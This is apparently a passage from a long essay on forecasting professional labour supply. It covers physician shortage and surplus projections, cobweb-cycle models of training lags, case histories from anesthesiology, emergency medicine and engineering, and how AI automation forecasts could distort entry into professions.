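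If the economy grew by only 1% a year, the same rule would raise demand by 16%, and a shortage of 200,000 physicians out of a million needed would shrink to about 62,000. But forecasts based on economic trends did have a better record up to 2000. Cooper notes that in 1988 Schwartz and colleagues used similar reasoning to conclude, correctly, that the surplus GMENAC predicted would not appear.

The same profession can seem to have too many members or too few, depending on the method used to estimate how many it needs. Roberfroid and colleagues describe a study that applied several methods to American ear, nose and throat specialists in 1994, when there were 7,006 of them. A needs-based estimate was that 6,611 were required, a surplus of 395, while a demand-based estimate was 8,860, a shortage of 1,854. Changing a key assumption within any one method could also turn a surplus into a shortage.

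### Was the error in supply or in demand?

Green and colleagues compared three old forecasts of physician supply with the actual number in 2000, counting physicians as each forecast had. GMENAC had forecast 643,000 twenty years earlier, and there were 674,000. Its forecast and those by the American Medical Association in 1988 and COGME in 1994 were all too low by less than 5%. Many of the physicians counted in 2000 were already working or training when GMENAC reported, and medical school classes stayed about the same size afterwards.

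Supply forecasts are not always this accurate. Roberfroid and colleagues found that a French forecast from 1982 was 9.7% too high after only six years. One made in 1992 was almost exactly right after two years but 7.4% too low after twelve. The AAMC's *Why Health Workforce Projections Are Worth Doing* compares forecasts of American supply in 2020 with an estimate of the actual figure. The estimate fell within the range of half the forecasts, and the older forecasts tended to be further off.

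GMENAC's error about demand was much larger. It forecast a supply of 643,000 physicians in 2000 and a surplus of 145,000, which means it thought the country would need 498,000. If all 674,000 had enough work, as Cooper argues, GMENAC underestimated demand by 176,000, or 35% of its own estimate.

Some of this error came from population growth. GMENAC expected 247 physicians per 100,000 people in 2000, which implies a population of about 260 million, but the census that year counted 281 million. Raising GMENAC's requirement in proportion adds about 40,000 physicians. The other 136,000 are there because the country had about 25% more physicians per person than GMENAC's panels had thought necessary.

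Cooper attributes the growth in demand mainly to rising incomes, which let the country afford more care, and to new technology from medical research, which gave it more kinds of care to buy. GMENAC had thought that one cardiologist could serve 31,420 people. By 2004 there was one for every 13,156, according to Green and colleagues.

Technology can also reduce the demand for a specialist's work. In *Health Manpower and Government Planning* (1981), the economist Comanor wrote that tranquillisers had substantially cut the hospital care some patients needed, while new surgical techniques had increased it for others. A planner in 1980 would have had to guess which kind of discovery would come next in each specialty. Planners who try to allow for AI now have the same difficulty.

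Managed care explains more of the failure in the 1990s. Weiner and others expected it to spread and to keep restricting care, but patients resented the restrictions. American Medical News reported in 2005 that managed care had limited visits less than forecasters expected and that HMOs had fallen out of favour. Even a forecast with perfect HMO staffing figures could have been wrong, because the outcome also depended on how much restriction the public would accept.

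Forecasters also had to guess how many hours physicians would work. Cooper wrote that women practised 20 to 25% less than men on average, and expected them to make up 45% of physicians by 2020. If their share rose from 25% to 45% and this difference stayed the same, the same number of physicians would do nearly 5% less work. But Roberfroid and colleagues warn that the difference is changing quickly.

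### Why small errors matter so much

A surplus is the difference between two large numbers, so a small percentage error in either can change it greatly. Suppose planners forecast a supply of 850,000 physicians and a demand for 800,000, which leaves a surplus of 50,000. If demand turns out to be 5% higher, the country needs another 40,000 physicians, and four-fifths of the surplus disappears. If demand is 6.25% higher, there is no surplus. The table shows the surplus when each forecast may be off by 5%, with shortages as negative numbers.

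| | Demand 760,000 | Demand 800,000 | Demand 840,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply 807,500 | 47,500 | 7,500 | −32,500 |
| Supply 850,000 | 90,000 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Supply 892,500 | 132,500 | 92,500 | 52,500 |

The long-range supply forecasts were accurate to within about 5%, much better than GMENAC's forecast of demand. Even if planners could forecast both supply and demand to within 5%, they could not rule out either a surplus of 132,500 physicians, which would justify cutting medical school places, or a shortage of 32,500, which would justify adding them.

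A change in how many physicians leave can have a similar effect. *The physician shortage by specialty*, from Becker's Physician Leadership, cites a Yale study that found annual attrition rose from 3.5% to 4.9% between 2013 and 2019. In a workforce of 850,000, the increase means almost 12,000 more departures each year. If the planners had assumed the lower rate and the higher one lasted, the surplus of 50,000 would be gone within five years.

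HRSA's forecast of the physician shortage fell by about 46,000 physicians between its November 2024 and December 2025 reports, even though the newer forecast extends a year further. A student who entered medical school between the two reports had barely begun training when the second came out. If schools had set their intake by the first report, they would have been preparing for a shortage a third larger than the one forecast in the second.

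A national total can also hide a shortage in one specialty and a surplus in another. In HRSA's newest forecast, the country has 66% of the vascular surgeons it needs in 2038 but 116% of the emergency physicians, according to Today's Hospitalist. An emergency physician can't fill a vascular surgery vacancy without years of further training. Shortages also vary by location. Becker's Physician Leadership reports that HRSA expects metropolitan areas to have 95% of the physicians they need and other areas to have 42%. Training more physicians will not close that gap if most of them settle in cities.

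### Did the warnings prevent the surplus?

Forecasters can argue that a forecast failed because people acted on it. The AAMC notes that students may avoid a specialty if they expect a surplus, and that governments may change how much they spend on training. It therefore distinguishes a projection, which describes what may happen under stated assumptions, from a prediction of what will happen.

There were 31,000 more physicians in 2000 than GMENAC had forecast, so its warning did not prevent a surplus by discouraging training. GMENAC had already assumed that the intake of MD schools would stop growing after 1982–83, so the end of that growth does not explain why the forecast surplus of 145,000 physicians failed to appear. The warning may have stopped schools from expanding further, but the forecast never included the physicians they would then have trained.

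The argument is more plausible for the shortage COGME forecast in 2004, because COGME also asked for more medical students. Any extra students who enrolled soon afterwards could have finished training before 2020 and reduced the shortage. To credit the forecast with any reduction, one would have to know how many places schools added because of it.

According to Cooper, Canada cut medical school capacity in the 1990s, when policy experts thought that limiting the number of physicians would limit spending, and later ran short of physicians.

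### Who gains from a forecast of shortage or surplus?

Physicians already in practice can gain when a forecast of surplus keeps competitors out. Comanor objected that GMENAC wanted to restrict foreign-trained doctors even though it forecast its largest shortage in general psychiatry, which depended heavily on them. The committee also wanted the government to watch the growing numbers of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who could do some of a physician's work for less. Comanor noted that the committee did not consider how patients might benefit from being able to choose them.

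Medical schools and teaching hospitals, which the AAMC represents, gain instead from a forecast of shortage. When the association published its 2024 forecast, its president, David Skorton, called for "sustained and increased investments in training new physicians", according to the AAMC. News reports can also make the shortage sound more certain than the forecast does. The summary of *Rural communities bear the brunt of healthcare workforce shortage* (Hughes, 2026) gives the shortage as 86,000 physicians by 2036, the top of the AAMC's range.

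But these interests do not explain the record well. The AAMC supported proposals to trim training in the 1990s, when its members had as much to gain from expansion as they do now. In 2024, it also lowered its highest estimate of the shortage. HRSA, a government agency that does not represent medical schools, forecasts a larger shortage than the AAMC does.

Forecasts for a single specialty deserve more suspicion, because members of that specialty usually make them. Roberfroid and colleagues cite a 2004 forecast that the United States would have too many paediatricians. The forecasters suggested that paediatricians could offer children more services, take on young adults as patients, or compete for children who were seeing other doctors. If this succeeded, all the paediatricians would have work, and the surplus would never appear in employment figures.

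### Does the missing surplus prove the forecast wrong?

Patients usually rely on physicians to tell them which tests and treatments they need, so physicians with time to spare may be able to create work for themselves. Economists call this supplier-induced demand. GMENAC believed this happens, and expected extra physicians to raise the cost of care rather than compete for patients by charging less. If GMENAC was right, a country could train far more physicians than it needs and still have almost none out of work.

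Cooper disputes this, citing studies in which induced demand had only a small and inconsistent effect on total health spending. But even without induced demand, whether there was a surplus depends on what one compares supply with. Under GMENAC's standards, the United States needed one physician for about every 523 people. By 2004 it had one for every 376, according to Green and colleagues, who counted physicians as GMENAC had. That was about 218,000 more physicians than it needed by those standards. These additional physicians had jobs, even though the surplus was larger than the one forecast for 2000.

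GMENAC was therefore wrong if the surplus it predicted meant physicians without enough paid work. Whether it was wrong about need depends on how much good the additional care did. Green and colleagues describe a 2002 study by Lurie, which found that areas with many generalists did no better on death rates, patient satisfaction or quality of care than areas with fewer. Miami, for example, had 92 generalists per 100,000 people, while Houston had 58. Comparisons between cities can miss benefits if sicker populations attract more physicians, and a study of generalists provides little evidence about whether the extra cardiologists were worthwhile.

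Falling incomes and fewer patients per physician can indicate a surplus that does not show up in unemployment figures, though Roberfroid and colleagues caution that no single indicator is reliable. For example, incomes may fall because an insurer cuts the fees it pays, and patient numbers may fall because physicians spend longer with each patient.

Planners for AI oversight will also have to distinguish need from paid demand, and need is hard to define. The Robert Graham Center's *Excess, Shortage, or Sufficient Physician Workforce* argues that nobody can make a realistic projection until people agree on the health outcomes they want and on a workforce that could achieve them.

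## Why does long training produce cycles of shortage and glut?

American planners mainly misjudged the demand for physicians, which kept changing unexpectedly. But even a single change in demand can cause decades of alternating shortage and glut in a profession if students choose it for its current pay and qualify years later. Economists call this a cobweb cycle because it looks like a spider's web on a graph of supply and demand. Smith, Seaman and Adamov note in *Human Capital Investments Among Veterinarians* (2021) that economists first applied the idea to farming, where growers choose their crops long before the harvest.

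The National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) describes how the cycle would work among engineers. If demand rises suddenly, as it did when the United States founded NASA in 1958, universities can't produce more engineers immediately, so pay jumps and employers complain of a shortage for about four years. The high pay attracts more students than the profession needs in the long run. When they graduate, pay drops and people start talking about a glut. Fewer students then choose engineering, and four years later employers are short of engineers again.

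### The simplest version

The simplest model needs only two numbers. Let *b* be the percentage by which pay falls when there are 1% too many new graduates, and *d* the percentage by which entry rises when pay is 1% higher. If this year's graduating class is 20% too large, pay is 20*b*% below its balanced level, and 20*bd*% fewer students than usual start training. They graduate one training lag later, so that class is 20*bd*% too small. In general:

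*deviation of the next class = −bd × deviation of this class*

A positive deviation is an excess of graduates, a negative one is a shortage, and each step takes one training lag.

Suppose *b* is 0.4 and *d* is 2, so *bd* is 0.8. An excess of 20% lowers pay by 8%, which lowers entry by 16%. One training lag later, the graduating class is 16% too small, so pay is 6.4% above its balanced level and entry is 12.8% above its own. If training takes ten years, a glut in 2026 leads to a shortage in 2036 and another glut in 2046, so the full cycle lasts two training lags, or 20 years.

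The swings die out if *bd* is below 1, though at 0.8 a 20% glut takes 70 years to shrink to a deviation of about 4%. If *bd* is 1, gluts and shortages of 20% alternate forever. If it is 1.2, a 20% glut leads to a 24% shortage and then a 29% glut. The swings can't grow forever, because entry can't fall below zero.

In this version, the length of training determines how far apart the gluts are but not their size. A profession that trains people for ten years would have swings as large as one that trains them for two, but they would happen more slowly.

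### When pay depends on the whole profession

New graduates probably affect pay less than this model implies. In the earlier example of a profession with 1,000 experts and 30 graduates a year, a class that is 20% too large adds only six extra people. If employers can choose among all 1,000 experts, pay depends on the total number of experts, so one large class barely changes it. Many large classes in a row lower pay a lot, and the extra experts stay in the profession for about thirty years.

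To follow the stock over time, let *x*(*t*) be its deviation from balance in year *t*, so that *x* = 0.1 means 10% too many experts. Let δ be the yearly attrition and τ the training lag. When the profession is in balance, the graduates exactly replace the leavers. Now suppose that entry falls by *k*% for every 1% of excess stock. The yearly change in *x*, written *x*′, is then:

*x′(t) = −δx(t) − βx(t − τ), where β = δk*

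The δ term reflects attrition. A profession with too many members loses more of them each year than it would in balance. The β term reflects entry. People who graduate in year *t* chose the profession τ years earlier, and fewer chose it if there was a glut then.

Suppose 3% of experts leave the profession each year, and the number of students starting training falls by 5% for each 1% of excess experts. If there are 1,100 experts where 1,000 would be enough, 33 leave each year and only 15 students start training instead of the usual 30. If training takes ten years and the glut has already lasted that long, 15 people graduate each year and the number of experts falls by 18. It eventually returns to 1,000, but the classes graduating over the next ten years are still small because they started training during the glut. The number of experts therefore keeps falling, and the profession goes straight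 from a glut into a shortage.

If β is no larger than δ, meaning that a 1% excess cuts entry by 1% or less, the swings die out however long the training takes. If β is larger, they stop dying out once the training lag is long enough. To find that limit, assume a cycle that repeats for ever at the same size, *x*(*t*) = cos(ω*t*), where ω measures how fast it goes round. Substituting this into the equation gives two conditions:

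*cos(ωτ) = −δ/β and ω = β sin(ωτ)*

The squares of a sine and a cosine add up to 1, so ω = √(β² − δ²), and the limit is:

*τ = arccos(−δ/β) / √(β² − δ²)*

with the angle in radians. Swings shrink if training is shorter than this and grow if it is longer. With 3% attrition, the limit is about 12 years if a 1% excess cuts entry by 5%, and about 22.5 years if it cuts entry by 3%. The table, from a numerical solution of the same equation, shows the size of each swing as a percentage of the one before.

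| Training lag | 1% excess cuts entry by 3% | 1% excess cuts entry by 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 3% | 24% |
| 10 years | 35% | 80% |
| 15 years | 65% | 126% |
| 20 years | 89% | 163% |

When pay depends on the whole stock of experts, longer training makes the swings larger as well as slower. With a ten-year lag and the 5% response, a full cycle takes about 37 years. That is longer than most careers, so few people would see enough of it to recognise it as a cycle.

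This is an illustration, not a forecast for any profession. It assumes that demand stays constant, nobody looks ahead, no experts arrive from abroad, and experts of every age are equally likely to leave. In reality, members of an unusually large class retire at about the same time, which can start a new shortage. The equation also works only for small deviations. If a 1% excess cuts entry by 5%, a 20% excess would stop entry altogether.

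The lag should also be measured from when people commit to a field, which can be well after they start training. American medical students can wait until near the end of medical school to choose radiology, so the lag for radiology is closer to six years than to ten. Limits on training places also weaken the cycle. British radiology has so many applicants that if half of them lost interest, the rest could still fill every place. But a government can create its own cobweb cycle if it sets the number of places according to the current shortage or glut.

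### What happened to American engineers

Much of the evidence for cobweb cycles concerns engineers. In *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (1976), the labour economist Richard Freeman analysed the American market from 1948 to 1972. In Freeman's model, more first-year students choose engineering when engineers' starting pay is high relative to pay in other professions. Starting pay rises with spending on research and with the output of durable goods such as machinery, and falls with the number of new engineering graduates. When a large class graduates, fewer students therefore enter the following year.

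*Engineering Undergraduate Enrollment and the Engineering Labor Market* (Syverson, 1988) repeated this analysis with almost the same results and extended it to 1984. First-year enrolment in engineering rose from 30,100 in 1950 to 78,757 in 1957, then fell to 64,707 in 1962. It recovered to 79,872 in 1965, dropped to 51,925 in 1973, and reached 115,303 in 1982. Population change can't explain the drop after 1965, because the number of 18-year-old men was rising.

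These swings only partly match the simple cobweb model. An engineering degree takes four to five years, so the model predicts peaks eight to ten years apart. The peaks of 1957 and 1965 fit, but the next came 17 years later. The NASA example also fits badly, since enrolment was lower in 1962 than in 1958.

Changes in research spending may explain much of the irregularity. The federal government cut its research budget from the mid-1960s, before the slump in enrolment, and research spending was growing quickly again before the peak of 1982. Syverson found that research spending alone accounted for 94% of the variation in engineers' starting pay between 1948 and 1972. Two series that both mostly rise over time will often match this closely even if neither causes the other, so the figure is weaker evidence than it looks. But it suggests that many of the swings were responses to new changes in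 demand rather than delayed effects of earlier ones.

Freeman later reviewed the research in *Elasticities of Demand for Educated Labor and Elasticities of Supply of Educated Labor* (1982) and concluded that engineering has cobweb-like fluctuations but that they are "stable and dampened", so supply would greatly overshoot only after a large shock. When pay in a profession rises by 1%, entry typically rises by less than 1% in the short run and by 3 to 4% in the long run.

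Freeman's estimates can also give a rough value for *k*, the fall in entry caused by a 1% excess. They imply that when the number of more-educated workers rises by 1% relative to less-educated workers, their relative pay falls by 0.5 to 1%. If pay in a single profession reacts in the same way, a 1% excess of experts eventually cuts entry by 1.5 to 4%. Even at 4%, with 3% attrition, the swings die out unless training takes more than about 16 years. However, employers may find it harder to replace radiologists than graduates in general. Radiologists' pay would then react more strongly to a shortage or glut, and the limit on training time would be shorter.

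Engineering also has reserves that other professions lack. In 2013, only 38% of Americans with a bachelor's degree in engineering said they worked as engineers (Kuehn and Salzman, 2018, *The Engineering Labor Market*). Some of the others could presumably return if pay rose. Employers can also recruit abroad, and the National Academy of Engineering notes that temporary visas let the number of engineers adjust within about a year. Hospitals short of radiologists can recruit abroad too, but they can't draw on a large group of qualified radiologists who do other work.

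Law, by contrast, does not seem to have had a cobweb cycle. Syverson describes a 1977 study by the economist Peter Pashigian, who found that the supply of American lawyers responded too slowly to produce one, partly because law schools took time to add places.

### Do students look ahead?

The cobweb model assumes that students expect today's pay to last. 80,000 Hours' *Why are wages less stable in skilled professions?* quotes the economist George Borjas, whose textbook says that cobwebs arise "because students are misinformed". That assumption conflicts with the theory of rational expectations, which holds that people use all the information they have and so do not keep making the same mistake. For example, a student who sees crowded engineering classes can work out that many others will be looking for engineering jobs in four years.

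Foresight makes a large difference even if only some students have it. Suppose a share *f* of students correctly predict what graduates will earn when they qualify, and the rest go by today's pay. In the simple model, the deviation of the next class then depends partly on itself, because the students who look ahead allow for it. Solving for it changes the multiplier from *bd* to:

*bd(1 − f) / (1 + bdf)*

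If *bd* is 0.8 and half the students look ahead, the multiplier is 0.29. A 20% glut then leads to a shortage of 6% instead of 16%. If *bd* is 1.5, the swings grow when no one looks ahead, but when half the students do, the multiplier falls to 0.43 and the swings die out quickly. If everyone looks ahead, the next class is the right size.

Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, modeled how American students choose engineering. The National Research Council's *Forecasting Demand and Supply of Doctoral Scientists and Engineers* (2000) describes an earlier version of their model. In the model, pay depends on demand and the total number of engineers, and students choose engineering based on what they expect to earn over a career. Ryoo and Rosen tested several assumptions about how students form these expectations, including that they look only at current pay. They concluded that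 students look ahead to some extent, so supply is less volatile than in a simple cobweb model.

They also found that entry is "remarkably sensitive" to career prospects. For example, the number of American petroleum engineering graduates rose fourfold between 2003 and 2013 after pay jumped, according to *Dynamics of Engineering Labor Markets*. Such strong responses would produce violent cycles if students looked only at current pay.

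It is hard to tell whether students respond to current pay or anticipate future conditions, because a large class discourages new entrants either way. In Freeman's model, the class lowers the pay that students see now, while in Ryoo and Rosen's, students expect to compete with that class for work. Smith and colleagues review evidence for both views. One study found that students' choice of subject followed pay from three years earlier, when they were in their first year. Another found that people who chose to become teachers had often considered future conditions, though the evidence was weaker for secondary school teachers. Smith and colleagues think the truth is probably between the two views.

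The effect of longer training also depends on whether students look ahead. QuantEcon's *Rosen schooling model*, a programming lesson for economists, simulates Ryoo and Rosen's model with training of four, seven and ten periods. Demand for engineers jumps, then loses a fifth of the remaining increase each period, leaving 41% of the increase after four periods, 21% after seven and 11% after ten. Students who look ahead know that the longer they train, the less of the increase will remain when they qualify, so fewer of them respond when training is longer. Students who go by current pay would respond just as strongly however long the training took.

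### Why foresight helps less with AI

Students can count how many people are training ahead of them, but nobody can look up the automation date, the year from which AI can do a task well enough that no human expert is needed for it. Students have to guess it, and because they follow the same news and forecasts, a large share of each year's applicants may be wrong in the same direction. If they guessed independently, some would guess too early and others too late, and many of their errors would cancel out.

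Suppose the profession of 1,000 experts described earlier has a ten-year training lag, and many people believe a forecast that AI will take over its work within ten years. Entry falls from 30 to 15 a year for five years, until people stop believing the forecast. In year 15 the profession has 925 experts. Unless AI has taken over the work by then, this is a 7.5% shortage, and students who respond to it will need ten years to qualify.

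Students who expect automation to come late could prevent a shortage by filling the empty training places, since they would expect little competition and high pay. This works only if enough people disagree with the forecast of early automation and can risk a decade of training on their own view.

Experience can't correct the mistake in time either. Students can learn from earlier booms and slumps that high pay rarely lasts, and 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, suggests averaging a profession's pay over many years. That should help against an ordinary cobweb cycle. But AI takes over a given task only once, and radiologists' past pay is a poor guide to what they will earn after it does. Economists at the National Research Council's workshop raised a similar problem about scientists with doctorates. Students entering these fields most need to know when demand will start to fall, but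 such turning points show up in the data only years later.

Ryoo and Rosen conclude that governments should not subsidise technical training ahead of demand unless they know more about the future market than students and employers do. Few governments can claim to know more about when the work will be automated. But governments have another reason to pay for training, because a hospital's budget may not reflect how much patients benefit when experts check an AI system. In that case, too few people may train even if everyone forecasts pay correctly.

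### When employers stop hiring juniors

In professions where people train in junior jobs, employers can start a similar cycle by themselves. *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations* (Friebel, Huang and colleagues, 2026) models firms that have a fixed number of tasks and employ seniors and juniors. A senior completes more tasks than a junior. Juniors who are given work have some chance of becoming seniors in the next period, and some people at both levels leave.

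When AI makes seniors more productive, they can do most of the work, so firms hire very few juniors. By the next period some seniors have left and hardly any juniors have learned enough to replace them. Firms then hire many juniors to fill the gap. In one of the paper's simulations, AI makes seniors 73% more productive and juniors 2% more productive. The model's equations then give these numbers of workers:

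| Period | Seniors | Juniors |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 41 | 43 |
| 1 | 41 | 1 |
| 2 | 24 | 40 |
| 3 | 30 | 26 |
| 4 | 28 | 31 |
| Long run | 29 | 30 |

The number of seniors follows the same pattern as in the simple cobweb. Each period, its deviation from the long-run level is 35% as large as in the previous period and in the opposite direction. Friebel and colleagues call the people who would have started in period 1 a "lost cohort" because they have little chance to work or learn. The next cohort benefits from the shortage that follows.

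AI does not always cause these swings. In another of the paper's simulations, AI makes juniors 35% more productive and seniors only 4%. The number of juniors falls from 43 to 30, then rises steadily to 36. Swings occur when one senior can do the work of enough juniors, or when juniors learn fast enough. If AI greatly speeds up learning and seniors without work lose their skills, the model alternates endlessly between periods when firms hire no juniors and periods when they need many.

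This cycle occurs even though firms and workers in the model look ahead. Firms hire only the juniors they need for current work. Even when a firm values its own seniors more than outside ones, an extra junior's wage exceeds what the chance of gaining another senior is worth to it. Pay also gives no advance sign of the shortage, because in the basic model it moves to its new level as soon as AI arrives and stays there. In a version where seniors and juniors complement each other, seniors' relative pay does rise during a shortage, which benefits the few people hired as juniors during the freeze.

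The simulations show what could happen, but their numbers don't come from a real profession. In the example, 41% of seniors leave each period, which would take about 17 years at 3% attrition a year. The hiring freeze would therefore last far longer than any firm plans ahead. The result also depends on the amount of work staying fixed. If cheaper services attract enough new customers, firms need more people immediately, and the cycle starts with a boom in junior hiring instead of a freeze.

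Friebel and colleagues compare the model with American job advertisements from 2018 to 2025. After 2022, more technology and finance firms advertised no junior jobs, and junior advertisements fell relative to senior ones. This is consistent with a hiring freeze, but they warn that other forces could explain the decline. The data also can't be used to test whether the model is right about the cycle, because they end before a shortage of seniors or a surge in junior hiring could be expected.

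## What happened when students acted on forecasts of a glut or a shortage?

Some students consider forecasts as well as current pay when they choose a profession, so a predicted glut can lead to a shortage if it scares enough of them away. In the United States, fewer applicants chose anesthesiology in the 1990s and emergency medicine in the 2020s, around the time that experts predicted too many doctors in each specialty. Many scientists and petroleum engineers who trained amid predictions of a shortage later had trouble finding work.

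### Anesthesiology

After medical school, future anesthesiologists in the United States do a year of general clinical work and then three years of anesthesia training. In 1992, 1,904 people started the anesthesia years, 1,609 of them from American medical schools, according to Grogono (2004), in *The Abt Report*. The specialty's leaders worried that managed care and changes in surgery would leave too little work for so many anesthesiologists. In August 1993, the American Society of Anesthesiologists commissioned a forecast from the consulting firm Abt Associates.

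In September 1994, Abt reported that the country was training about 30% too many anesthesiologists, even on its most optimistic assumptions. On its most pessimistic assumptions, the country needed to train none for the next 16 years.

Grogono recalls that hospital departments and private practices then put off hiring because they expected plenty of applicants at lower pay. New graduates found few openings, which made the glut look real. More than a fifth of the residents who started anesthesia training in 1994 left before their third year. Medical school deans heard the same warnings, and Grogono thinks their influence on students did the most harm in the long run. The *Wall Street Journal* ran an article on the specialty on 17 March 1995, according to *wall street journal article*, a thread on a medical student forum.

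In 1996, only 143 people chose anesthesiology in the Match, while more than 1,800 residents finished training in the specialty, according to Tremper in *Perfect Storm Survey*. Training programmes then brought the new class to about 800 by recruiting outside the Match, mostly doctors from foreign medical schools.

The figure of 143 is too low to include everyone who matched. The American Society of Anesthesiologists' *The Time for Future Doctors to Enter Anesthesiology Is Now* (1998) says that 170 American medical graduates entered the specialty in 1996. In *NRMP Match stats for Anesthesia*, a forum user called skypilot posted a table with almost the same number for that group and a total of 323 with the other groups included. The 143 may cover only students in their final year at American medical schools.

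| Match | MD graduates of US schools | Osteopathic graduates | Graduates of foreign schools | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 169 | 14 | 140 | 323 |
| 1998 | 388 | 17 | 235 | 640 |
| 2000 | 549 | 55 | 192 | 796 |
| 2002 | 904 | 89 | 98 | 1,091 |

The size of a whole class fell by 56%, from 1,800 to 800. By Grogono's count, the number of American graduates starting the anesthesia years of training fell by 69%, from 1,609 in 1992 to 493 in 1997. A drop from 1,800 to 143 would be 92%, but those figures aren't comparable because 1,800 is a whole class and 143 includes only some of the people who joined through the Match.

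The small classes finished training around 2000, and Tremper puts the resulting shortage at roughly 3,000 anesthesiologists. In *Evidence of a current and lasting national anesthesia personnel shortfall*, Schubert and colleagues (2001) estimated a shortage of 1,200 to 3,800, or 3.6 to 10.9% of the number needed. They assumed that supply matched demand in 1994 and that demand then grew by 2 to 3% a year. If there was a surplus in 1994, as Abt believed, the shortage in 2001 was smaller than they estimated. The shortage raised pay, which put the most strain on the departments that trained new anesthesiologists. By 1999 many of these departments needed money from their hospitals to keep their teaching staff.

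Abt had underestimated demand for anesthesiologists, as GMENAC had for physicians in general. Grogono reports that the country trained an average of 1,360 anesthesiologists a year in the decade after Abt's report, which was more than in any of Abt's scenarios. There was still a shortage. The professional society estimated in 1998 that 400 to 800 new anesthesiologists a year would be enough to replace those who left, so the total number of anesthesiologists probably kept growing throughout the slump.

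Anesthesiology recovered slowly from its slump in the 1990s. *Is There a Shortage of Anesthesia Providers in the United States?* (Daugherty, Fonseca Benito and colleagues, 2010) estimated a shortage of 3,800 anesthesiologists in 2007. *Status of the Anesthesia Workforce in 2011* (Schubert, Eckhout and colleagues) reported that entry to the specialty was the highest in more than a decade around 2011, but still below its 1993 level. By 2018 the specialty offered 1,855 training places and filled 97.2% of them, the American Society of Anesthesiologists reported. *Anesthesiology Residency Matching* still describes a shortage, but attributes it to an ageing population, more surgery and too little money for training places, so the slump can explain little of it.

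### Emergency medicine

In August 2021, Marco, Courtney and colleagues forecast in *The Emergency Medicine Physician Workforce* that the United States would have 7,845 more emergency physicians in 2030 than it needed. They assumed that supply matched demand at the start, that training would expand by 2% a year and that 3% of emergency physicians would leave each year. They also expected emergency visits to rise 11% above their 2018 level, and nurse practitioners and physician assistants to handle 20% of visits.

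Emergency medicine had previously filled almost all its training places. The table combines figures from *Five-Year Trends in Emergency Medicine Match Results and Future Outlook* (Sheng, Simon and colleagues, 2025) with the 2026 results from the organisation that runs the Match (NRMP, 2026).

| Match | Places | Applicants | Filled in the Match | Unfilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,840 | 3,734 | 2,826 | 14 |
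| 2022 | 2,921 | 3,081 | 2,702 | 219 |
| 2023 | 3,010 | 2,765 | 2,456 | 554 |
| 2024 | 3,026 | 3,574 | 2,891 | 135 |
| 2025 | 3,068 | 3,753 | 3,003 | 65 |
| 2026 | 3,198 | – | 3,058 | 140 |

Between 2021 and 2023, the number of places filled in the Match fell by 370 while hospitals added 170 places, so almost a third of the increase in unfilled places came from expansion. Hospitals had reasons to expand regardless of the forecast. Murphy (2023), then president of the Emergency Medicine Residents' Association, points out in *EMRA's Response to the 2023 EM Match* that residents cost less than qualified physicians and that the government pays part of residents' salaries. Murphy adds that antitrust law bars the body that accredits American residencies from considering the job market. Nobody had the authority to stop hospitals from opening programmes in a specialty with a forecast surplus.

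Murphy reports that unmatched applicants took 501 of the 554 unfilled places in a second round of applications during the same week. So even in 2023, the worst year of the slump, about 2,957 people got training places in emergency medicine, more than the 2,840 places that existed in 2021.

The mix of trainees changed much more than their number. The number of final-year students from American MD schools who matched into emergency medicine fell from 1,765 in 2021 to 1,274 in 2023, then rose to 1,377 in 2025. The number from osteopathic schools rose from 790 in 2021 to 1,078 in 2025. Applications from graduates of foreign schools also rose, from 487 in 2023 to 835 in 2024.

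Even if all 554 places had stayed empty and the same number had gone unfilled every year after 2023, most of the forecast surplus would have remained. Assuming three years of training, the five classes due to finish between 2026 and 2030 would have had 2,770 fewer graduates in total, about a third of the forecast surplus. It is too early to know whether the surplus will appear, though HRSA still forecasts one for 2038.

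### Forecasts of too few scientists and engineers

In 1989 the National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's basic research, published *Future Scarcities of Scientists and Engineers*. The following year Richard Atkinson, a former director of the foundation, warned in the journal *Science* of a national crisis in the making. But people who earned doctorates in the 1990s faced a weak job market.

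The forecast cannot have started this glut, because the PhDs looking for work in the early 1990s had enrolled before it came out. Students who enrolled in 1989 because of it would not have finished their doctorates until about 1995. The forecast may have made the glut worse in the later 1990s by attracting more students, but demand was also changing. For example, the end of the Cold War reduced spending on military research.

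Petroleum engineering has had two booms and at least one clear bust since the 1970s. The Trans-Alaska Pipeline and new oil exploration created many jobs, but then demand fell and oil companies hired few engineers for years. According to *Dynamics of Engineering Labor Markets*, the most common age of an American petroleum engineer in 2003 was just under fifty. Managers worried about what they called the "great crew change", when the engineers hired in the 1970s and 1980s would retire together. The years of little hiring had left too few mid-career engineers to replace them.

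Retirements were already raising petroleum engineers' pay when the oil price spiked in 2008. In 2014 dollars, their average starting pay rose from about $74,000 in 2008 to $91,000 in 2009 and $99,000 in 2013. American universities awarded 252 bachelor's degrees in petroleum engineering in 2003, 521 in 2008, 1,030 in 2011 and 1,383 in 2015. Many of the 2011 graduates must have started their degrees before pay jumped in 2009. The number of first-year students rose 55%, from 1,388 in 2011 to 2,153 in 2012.

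The oil price fell sharply in 2014 and early 2015, before those 2,153 students graduated. By February 2015 the oil industry had announced more than 100,000 job cuts worldwide. The Society of Petroleum Engineers found that two-thirds of that year's American graduates got jobs in oil and gas, down from 95% the year before.

In 2013 a current and a former head of petroleum engineering at Texas A&M University warned that enrolment was growing too fast, as it had in the 1980s. Texas A&M and the University of Texas at Austin limited their growth, but other universities did not. Mississippi State University, which had suspended its programme in 1995, reopened it in 2014. It expected 25 students in autumn 2015 and got 67. Limiting intake does little to protect the job prospects of a university's graduates if other universities take the students it turns down.

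### What limited the damage

Emergency medicine avoided a fall in headcount because other doctors took the places that American MD students had left. In 2026, about 9,700 applicants across all specialties did not get a first-year training place in the main Match. A specialty that loses applicants can recruit from this group within days, as long as hospitals keep the places open and consider people they would previously have turned down. But if students came to believe that AI would soon replace most kinds of doctor, many specialties would compete for this group, and the group might shrink.

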